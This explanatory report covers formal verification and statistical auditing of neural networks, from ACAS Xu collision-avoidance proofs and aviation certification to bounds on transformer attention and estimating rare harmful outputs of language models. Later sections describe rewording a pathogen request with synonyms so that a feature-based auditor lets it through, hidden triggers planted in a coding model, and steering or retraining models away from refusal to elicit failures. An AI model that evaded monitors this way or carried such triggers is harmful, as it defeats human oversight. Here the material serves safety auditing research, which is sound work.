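The ACAS Xu networks in the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark began as a way to save memory. Large commercial aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. Engineers have been developing a newer system, ACAS X, with a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. Its advice is either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The developers first stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

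Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The researchers restricted the last two to a few set values and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

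### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues used these networks in 2017 to demonstrate their verifier, Reluplex. The networks were small and had a real safety purpose, and engineers could write down precisely what some of the advice should be. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit each, the existing general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the optimisation solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

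The main experiment tested ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks that Reluplex decided.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
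| 4. Intruder directly ahead, a second case: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | proved | 28 |
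| 10. Consistent advice in one region | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Checking Property 6 on a single network took Reluplex two days and 548,496 splits, a tiny fraction of the worst-case number. The fastest proofs were of local robustness, but the time they took rose steeply with the size of the input set. Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same within a distance of 0.01 from one test point, and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

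Even the finished results were not strictly proofs. Reluplex is sound in theory, but Katz and colleagues ran it with rounded arithmetic to save time. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### What the proofs leave out

On reflection, the researchers judged the 35 violations of property 2 harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. The verifier's results were correct, but the property was badly specified. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had also shown. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

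Each proof covers one network and one region of its five inputs. A proof that the network advises "strong right" does not show that turning right avoids the collision, that the sensors measured the distance correctly, that the aircraft will turn as advised, or that the intruder will fly as expected. The proofs also do not cover the rule that selects among the 45 networks. Other software has to make that selection, because the time until loss of vertical separation varies continuously in flight and the networks exist only for set values of it.

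To prove that, a verifier has to analyse the network and the aircraft together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, built on VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbing or descending. It has nine networks of 100 hidden units each. The aircraft must avoid a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A verifier bounds the advice for a whole set of starting positions, works out every position the aircraft could reach a second later, bounds the advice for those, and so on. Any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next step.

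The benchmark is manageable because it simplifies how the two aircraft and the pilot behave. The aircraft keeps a constant horizontal speed, and the intruder flies level on a fixed course towards it. After "clear of conflict", the pilot chooses one of three vertical accelerations: an eighth of gravity up, an eighth down, or none. A proof under these assumptions does not apply to an intruder that climbs. The published description also gives the advised rates as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, both faster than sound, presumably in error for feet per minute. The error is harmless in a description, but a verifier would not detect it in a specification.

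### Structural coverage

Ordinary avionics software also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, and the industry settled on a substitute long before neural networks. Under DO-178C, the main standard for certifying airborne software, engineers derive tests from written requirements and then measure how much of the program's structure those tests exercised. The required coverage depends on how bad a failure could be. At level C (major failures), the tests must run every statement. At level B (hazardous failures), they must also take every decision both ways. At level A (catastrophic failures), they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

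Suppose a program sounds an alert if the intruder is close and converging, or if the pilot has pressed a test button. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A:

| Close | Converging | Button | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in "close", the first and third only in "converging", and the second and fourth only in "button". In each pair the outcome changes. Twenty conditions have over a million combinations, but as few as 21 tests may be enough to show that each condition can change the outcome. Those tests do not show that the program is right for the other combinations. They are useful because any code they fail to reach indicates that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

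Code coverage is almost useless for checking a neural network. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network is a short loop of multiplications and additions with one decision, whether the result is above zero. A single input would probably run every statement and take that decision both ways, because some of the network's 300 units will be active and others inactive. The network's behaviour depends on its 13,000 weights and biases, which code coverage doesn't measure because they are data.

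DO-178C's supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound. But DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed", as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes it. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing, though it notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

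### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for catastrophic failure in aviation is a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Earlier tests of the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which is far too few. Even if none had ended in failure and the simulations had matched real traffic, they would only have shown, at the same confidence, that the failure rate was below about two per million encounters.

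Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no method, however ingenious, avoids this problem. Their example uses a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would be expected to run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten this to 114 years, but they thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

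One alternative they considered was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and combine their outputs by majority vote. Suppose three versions each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, a rate testers could demonstrate in about 300,000 hours per version. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish this independence at such low rates.

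The last option is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, could be tested in 1.3 years. They dismiss this approach for flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second and could not process them much faster.

Butler and Finelli's dismissal no longer holds for a small neural network. If an ACAS Xu network gives advice once a second, 3 × 10⁹ hours amount to about 10¹³ inputs. Each takes roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations, so one modern graphics processor could plausibly run 100 million a second and finish in about thirty hours. Testing would still require knowing the right advice for all ten trillion inputs, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The simulated encounters must also match real ones closely enough to represent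 one-in-a-billion events accurately, and inputs a second apart in the same encounter are not independent.

### What EASA accepts as evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what could replace structural coverage for machine learning. Its answer is learning assurance, which means evidence about how the developer chose the data, trained the model and tested it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (2024), EASA sets objectives and suggests how a manufacturer might meet them. These are the ones closest to verification:

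| What the manufacturer must examine | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|
| Whether the trained model meets its requirements | Tests derived from the requirements, and an analysis showing that they cover every requirement |
| Whether training gives stable results | Analysis of changes in the training data, random starting values and similar factors |
| Whether the model is stable throughout its intended operating conditions | Test cases with disturbances such as sensor noise, including edge and corner cases |
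| Whether the model is robust in adverse conditions | Edge, out-of-range and adversarial test cases, with formal methods as a promising addition |
| Whether performance carries over to new data | A check of the predicted limits against the test data |
| Whether conversion to the aircraft's hardware preserved the model's properties | Specific verification methods, for example formal methods |

The firmest wording about formal methods is in the last row, where EASA expects that specific methods of this kind will be needed to address the gap between the proved network and the running one. For robustness, EASA describes formal methods as promising but "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to find adversarial inputs, which the developer can then add to the training data. This is useful for finding failures, but it doesn't use the tools' potential to prove that there are none.

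The limitation to local evaluations applies much less to ACAS Xu than to image networks, where the competition's verifiers handle only tiny changes to each picture. ACAS Xu's Property 1 covers every encounter with a sufficiently distant and slow intruder, and Reluplex proved it for 41 networks seven years before EASA published Issue 02.

EASA has also tried formal methods on an industrial network. *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises an April 2023 study with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, and maintenance crews use the estimates on the ground. EASA and Collins found that formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, could help to check the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. For instance, the intended behaviour might be that heavier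 wear never raises the predicted life. They concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs.

This evidence is encouraging, but the application is fairly forgiving. An estimate that is too low leads to an unnecessary inspection, and other maintenance checks may catch one that is too high, whereas a collision-avoidance system must be right within seconds.

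### Rules still in draft

As of early December 2026, Europe had neither final aviation rules for AI nor a finished technical standard for machine learning in aircraft. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

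Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a human may be remote or absent. An unmanned aircraft that follows ACAS Xu's advice without waiting for a remote pilot would probably count as advanced automation, for which EASA has only proposed guidance.

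The technical standard is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists the supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027.

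Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools or methods meet them. A manufacturer with a sound proof about a network therefore cannot yet look up how much testing the proof would replace.

### Why the proofs are still partial

The best verifiers in the 2026 competition resolved every query about the ACAS Xu networks, so computing time does not explain why certification would still rely on process evidence and tests for a network like these.

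The main thing missing is a complete specification. The ten properties cover some clear-cut situations, but proving a network right everywhere requires a statement of the right advice everywhere. The original table could serve as that statement, but requiring a network to match it everywhere would rule out improvements as well as errors. Katz and colleagues report that the networks sometimes outperform the table, because their output varies smoothly while the table's changes in steps. Somebody would have to decide where and how far the two may differ, and the experience with property 2 suggests that the first attempt would contain mistakes. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says more generally that learned behaviour is hard to describe fully by the usual method of breaking down a system's requirements into requirements for its parts.

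The manufacturer would also have to justify trusting the verifier. In the same paper, EASA proposes requiring approval for any AI-based tool whose output an organisation relies on in safety-related work without fully and independently checking it. Most neural network verifiers are conventional programs, but the same reasoning applies to them, especially since several returned wrong answers in the 2026 competition. The checkable proofs that the competition's organisers want would make it easier to justify trusting a verifier.

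Computing power does limit the verification of stronger properties. EASA wants evidence that a model is stable throughout its operating conditions. The matching formal property is global robustness, which means that for any two inputs within a small distance of each other, the output scores differ by no more than a set amount. To prove it, Katz and colleagues had the verifier analyse two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only on small networks. For ACAS Xu, this method doubles the number of units from 300 to 600, and the search can't be confined to a small region. A camera system that looks for a runway has many thousands of inputs instead of five. More computing power could help with that, but it would not help anyone define "runway" as a set of pixel values, which nobody can do.

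## Proofs about language models

A language model takes as input a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every possible next token. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so an auditor could in principle try them all. A computer can run every input to a toy model with 64 tokens and four positions, since there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, both ordinary sizes, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe and too many for any computer to run.

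*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every input, because any input it skips could be the one that fails. Choosing the prompts cleverly does not avoid this. A shorter proof has to use the model's weights and a compact description of the inputs, such as a grammar or a logical formula, which lets the verifier reason about all of them at once.

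### Compact proofs

Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out, from a trained network's weights, what algorithm the network runs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that this understanding can shorten a proof. They trained small networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

The networks were transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. A head scores how relevant each token is to the current one, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax), and outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens. Each of these networks had one head and about 8,300 parameters.

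Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that the network's accuracy, averaged over all 17 million inputs, is at least some number b. Each proof consisted of a program that computes b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0 gives a short, valid proof but a useless bound, while one that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but requires the most operations.

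The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and studied one of them closely. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as an integer one smaller. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the weighted average. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The other 150 networks work the same way.

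This mechanism makes most of the 17 million checks unnecessary. Take one particular wrong answer. Suppose the head gives the four positions attention in the proportions w₁ to w₄, and the number at position j pushes the wrong answer's score above the right one's by gⱼ (usually a negative amount). The last number also adds an amount d directly, without going through the head. The wrong answer wins if

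d + (w₁g₁ + … + w₄g₄)/(w₁ + … + w₄) > 0,

which is the same as

w₁(g₁ + d) + … + w₄(g₄ + d) > 0.

Because each position contributes its own term, replacing the less harmful of two different distractors with a copy of the more harmful one can never help the network. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one more. That leaves at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. The program uses the worst case for the small effect of the order.

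Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies. The table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: work grows with the cube of the vocabulary | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: work grows roughly with the square | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cruder bound on the unexplained parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
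| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path, cruder bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations another sixteenfold lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and must assume that the approximation errors do as much harm as possible. These errors look like noise and largely cancel, but unless somebody can show why they cancel, the proof has to add up their worst cases. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models.

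Even the cubic bound, an accuracy of at least 95.31%, allows for 787,000 wrong answers, while the typical network makes about 13,000. The bound also does not show which inputs the network gets wrong. Sampling is good at estimating averages like this one. Ten thousand random inputs would normally give the accuracy to within about 0.06 points at 95% confidence, which is much tighter than the cubic proof, though not certain. To prove that a failure *never* happens, an auditor would need b to be exactly 1, which the shortcuts do not achieve.

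### Automating the proofs

Researchers had to write each compact proof by hand, for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that people train to reconstruct a model's internal values at many layers from a single short list of active features, ideally ones that a person can interpret. The proof replaces the model's internal values with the crosscoder's reconstruction and keeps track of the error. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

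εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and τₗ is the new error that the layer adds.

The error limit grows quickly because each layer can multiply the errors from earlier layers. If every layer can double an error and adds a new error of 1, the limit is 15 after four layers and 1,023 after ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against limiting this growth by training models whose layers never magnify differences much, because that would stop attention heads from concentrating sharply on one token. The max-of-four networks would then lose the mechanism that makes them accurate.

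The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bound excluded nothing for the whole model, but it was informative for a single multilayer perceptron, the block of ordinary units that follows each attention layer. Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit at once. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature activity at a unit. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 80% but made the reconstruction about 20% worse. The penalty reduces the proof's error terms, but they are still too large for a useful bound on the full model.

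### Why attention is hard to bound

Other researchers have extended the bound propagation used for image classifiers to transformers. In a ReLU network, every step except the ReLU is linear. An attention head, however, multiplies a query computed from the current token by a key computed from each token it might attend to, and both depend on the input. It later multiplies the resulting weights by further values.

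Suppose x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier needs a linear upper bound on xy. Both xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y are valid. At x = y = 0.5, each gives 0.5, twice the true value of 0.25. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so a verifier can adjust the weighting as it would the slope in the ReLU relaxation.

Two teams have used this freedom. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, adjust the average by gradient steps. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use the smaller of the two limits, which they rewrite with a ReLU:

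min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

They can then apply the existing relaxations for ReLU.

Both teams verified local robustness for small models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 checks on ten models, including a compressed language model called TinyBERT, and obtained better bounds than the previous best method on most of them. Huang and colleagues tested models with one to three attention layers and allowed only the numbers representing one word to change. For Yelp reviews, the average certified change to each number was 0.0275 with one layer and 0.0112 with three. A query on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, and finding the largest certified change for one word took about 15 queries, so one word could take 25 minutes.

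The fall from 0.0275 to 0.0112 may mean that the deeper model is more fragile or that the bounds became looser. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out that existing transformer verifiers can't distinguish these explanations because they don't guarantee how loose their bounds are. His method limits this looseness, and the limit shrinks with the square of the allowed change, so halving the change cuts the limit to about a quarter. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, his bounds were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

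Ataei also proved when a head's exact worst case is hard to compute. A computer can find it efficiently if the query is fixed, but if the query may vary too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the allowed change is large enough to shift the attention scores by a constant amount, no efficient method can even approximate the worst case well, assuming that P does not equal NP. The exact worst case is again efficient to compute if the auditor lists the permitted substitutes for each token. Real prompts do change by substituting tokens, but the result covers only a single head, and GPT-2 small feeds the output of each layer's twelve heads into the next layer.

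Larger models are a target for other teams too. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 project by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen to develop a zonotope-style method for large GPT models. (A zonotope is a many-sided shape that encloses the possible values and keeps track of how they depend on each other.)

### Certificates for GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shape related to the zonotope to certify facts about GPT-2's attention. The main property is that the token a head attends to most stays the same under every small change to the numbers that represent the input. The radius is the largest change allowed to each number. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which a deliberate search found no failure, so the property cannot hold in a larger share than this.

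| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | No failure found | CROWN | Intervals | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2,700 |

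Layer numbering starts at 0, so layer 1 is only the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. At that depth CROWN certifies almost nothing and does worse than plain intervals, because its backward pass through softmax breaks down. The new method certifies 47.9%, and the search leaves another 30% undecided. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, less than three times as many as GPT-2 small, but each input took more than 100 times as long, even at half the radius. The GPT-2 inputs were only eight tokens long.

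The layer 0 results are proofs, but the layer 1 results depend on an estimated error. To get past the first layer, the method approximates it with a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation's error. A formula gives a guaranteed limit, but on a small test model that limit was at least 75 times the error estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the sampled estimate, which they doubled for safety on GPT-2. A larger error could occur between the samples, so the 47.9% is strong evidence rather than a guarantee, although they describe the results as sound. They searched for counterexamples on 150 inputs at three radii each and found none. By the rule of three, even a perfect search on that many random inputs would only show that fewer than about 2% of inputs have a false certificate.

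The radius is a more serious limitation. At 0.001 to 0.002, it is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt that a user could type. In one experiment on BERT-tiny's first layer, the team used a region up to 3,500 times as wide, spanned by five rewordings of a sentence. The most-attended token provably stayed the same in 43 to 57% of cases for one attention head and in 0 to 57% for the other, depending on the sentence.

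At a radius of 0.002, the method also certified that GPT-2 small's first choice of next token stays ahead of the 19 runners-up for 45 of 50 inputs. It certified that the first choice stays ahead of the rest of the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens, for 20 of the 50. These results also rely on the sampled error estimate.

Auditors can use such certificates to test published claims about how a model works. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, at a radius of 0.001, the most-attended token was provably stable in 95% of cases for one head and in none for the other. A missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable, but an auditor would have good reason to rely more on the first head.

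### Certifying the auditor's tools

Auditors who inspect a model's internals often examine a second network instead of the model itself. Each unit in an MLP responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train the second network to imitate a layer, or reconstruct its values, using features that each have a readable label. Ladner and Althoff show how these features can mislead an auditor. When a request mentions cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features describe pathogen cultivation, and an auditor would block the request. When the request is reworded with synonyms that keep its meaning, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

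Researchers measured how common such shifts are in five families of open models. In one stand-in for GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed more than half of the 20 strongest features at the layer most affected. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about two of the 20 remained. Part of the change comes from GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next token changed for 21% of the single-word swaps.

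Ladner and Althoff bound the gap between a layer and its stand-in by subtracting one from the other and treating the difference as a network. They then search for the smallest δ for which a verifier can prove that every output of this network lies between −δ and δ for all inputs in a set. In GPT-2, the gap grows in later layers. Deliberate attacks also find larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain this. Taking the verifier's bounds into account when training a stand-in reduced the proved gap by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survive every change in the set.

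These proofs cover one layer at a time. They combine into a proof about the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs lie inside the set of inputs that the next layer's proof covers. Ladner and Althoff built each set from the internal values that sampled inputs produced, rather than from the previous layer's possible outputs. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set is about five times too small for the proofs to combine. Enlarging it loosens the bounds, which requires larger sets in later layers. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation on each layer or retraining the model to be easier to verify.

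Even if the match were perfect, the stand-in might have no feature for the dangerous behaviour. No verifier could detect that gap, and the auditor would never see the behaviour.

### Nobody has a formula for harm

Every property proved so far in this section can be written down exactly: the largest of four numbers, the token with the most attention, a difference smaller than δ. Gross and colleagues note that their method works for any performance measure with a formal specification, but there is no such specification for "harmful" or "deceptive".

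Suppose an auditor had unlimited computing power and ran a model on all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. They would know the exact probability of every possible answer to every prompt, and loose bounds, memory and NP-hardness would no longer be problems. Could the auditor then certify that the model never gives a harmful answer?

The claim that a language model never gives harmful answers would almost certainly be false if taken literally. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could by chance write any text, including instructions for a poison, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. The claim therefore has to be that harmful answers are less likely than some threshold. This part of the problem is fixable because someone can choose the threshold.

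The auditor must then sort the answers into harmful and harmless. A list of forbidden texts is precise, but it misses rewordings. A more promising idea is to have a second model, a classifier, score answers for harm, and to prove that it never flags an answer the first model is likely to give. This claim is exact, and unlimited computing power would settle it. But a classifier that is wrong about one text in a billion, though excellent for everyday use, is too inaccurate to define harm in a proof. Most models will repeat a text on request, so some prompt will make the model produce a harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, which makes the claim false. Even if the claim were true, the model could still give harmful answers that the classifier misses.

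The text alone often does not determine whether an answer is harmful. Knowing the lethal dose of a common drug is useful to both a nurse and a poisoner, who may send the model the same prompt. Some researchers hope to define harm by its consequences in an explicit model of the world, which would have to be accurate.

Deception is harder still, because it depends on what the model represents internally as well as on what it writes. A complete record of prompts and answers would not show whether a false sentence was a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, or whether a true one was meant to mislead. A definition of deception would have to refer to the model's internal values, such as a feature that is active when the model represents a statement as false. The auditor would then depend on the stand-ins whose gaps Ladner and Althoff measured.

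The specification is also incomplete on the input side. An auditor might want to prove that the model refuses a dangerous request however the user words it, but nobody has an exact description of all the possible wordings. A ten-word request with five options for each word already has about ten million versions. Ladner and Althoff avoid listing them by enclosing each word's synonyms in a region of the space of possible values. That region includes points that correspond to no word, and it leaves out rewordings with a different sentence structure.

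With unlimited computing power, auditors could still prove some useful things about language models. An auditor who distrusts a developer might worry that a coding model contains a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it write a particular destructive command. The auditor could then check the exact claim that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens gives this command a probability above one in a million. An exhaustive check would find any such trigger, including a well-chosen one that ordinary testing would probably miss. Computing power is the obstacle here, as it is to proving that a compressed version of a model always gives nearly the same probabilities as the original.

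Many other exact properties don't require a proof about the model. If a model must never output a certain password or call a tool outside an approved list, a few lines of ordinary code can check each output and block violations. An auditor can verify that code far more easily than the model. A proof about the model therefore often adds least for the properties that are easiest to specify.

For the claims that matter most to the public, auditors accept weaker evidence mainly because a proof needs a rule, fixed in advance, that judges every possible answer correctly, and such a rule is hard to define. The computation required is a secondary reason. Auditors instead run the model on chosen prompts and have people or other models grade the answers. Graders only have to judge those answers, and two graders who could never agree on a definition of harm may still agree on most of them.

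## Estimating rare failures by sampling

Auditors can estimate how often a language model fails by running it and grading its answers. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The cost depends on what each trial involves. This table uses illustrative prices of one cent for a short question and answer, and ten dollars for an agent that works on a task for hours.

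| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Bill at 1 cent | Bill at $10 | Daily failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion | 1 |

A frontier developer can easily afford $30,000, so for short answers cost is a poor excuse for not testing for failures as rare as one in a million. The same test for long agent tasks costs $30 million, which the developer might have to pay again for each new version of the model. A billion uses a day is a realistic scale, since *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone.

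These calculations assume that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a share s of them, n trials with no detected failures limit the failure rate to about 3/(sn), so a grader who misses half the failures doubles the number of trials needed for the same limit.

Measuring a rare failure rate takes more trials than ruling that rate out. The relative error of a sampled rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen, so reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures. If one trial in a billion fails, that takes about 10¹¹ trials, which would cost a billion dollars at one cent each. Calculating the rate exactly by checking every output is infeasible, since even GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations of a single prompt.

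### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. Because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it writes, the auditor can compute the probability of an answer y under the original model, p(y), and under the altered one, q(y). Each failure counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of samples.

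Suppose the original model produces a particular harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the altered model produces it with probability 0.1. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 copies, each weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. Sampling from the original model would have needed millions of trials.

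This method can badly underestimate the failure rate when the alteration misses a way of failing. Suppose both models also write a second harmful answer with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, so that the true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples will include the second answer only about 0.4% of the time. The other 99.6% of audits would report about 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true rate, and their data would show no sign of a problem. When an audit does include the second answer, that answer has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 10⁻³. The average over many audits is exactly right, but an auditor usually runs only one.

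Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the altered model by finding the direction in a model's internal values that goes with refusing a request and pushing the model away from it as it writes. They draw 1,000 answers per prompt. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the saving at 10 to 20 times for harmful answers with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also point out that this method needs examples of the failure to start, and that finding those examples is the original problem again when failures are much rarer.

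Iterative unalignment gets around this by retraining a copy of the model to fail. At each step, the copy writes a batch of answers, and training then makes the failure more likely while penalizing departures from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty keeps the copy from settling on one way of failing, and it grows when the weights p(y)/q(y) become too uneven.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most of their events were a given token appearing somewhere in a continuation of "Once upon a time". They chose such events because they could check the answer. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step, so they could work out a token's true probability from ordinary runs even if it never appeared.

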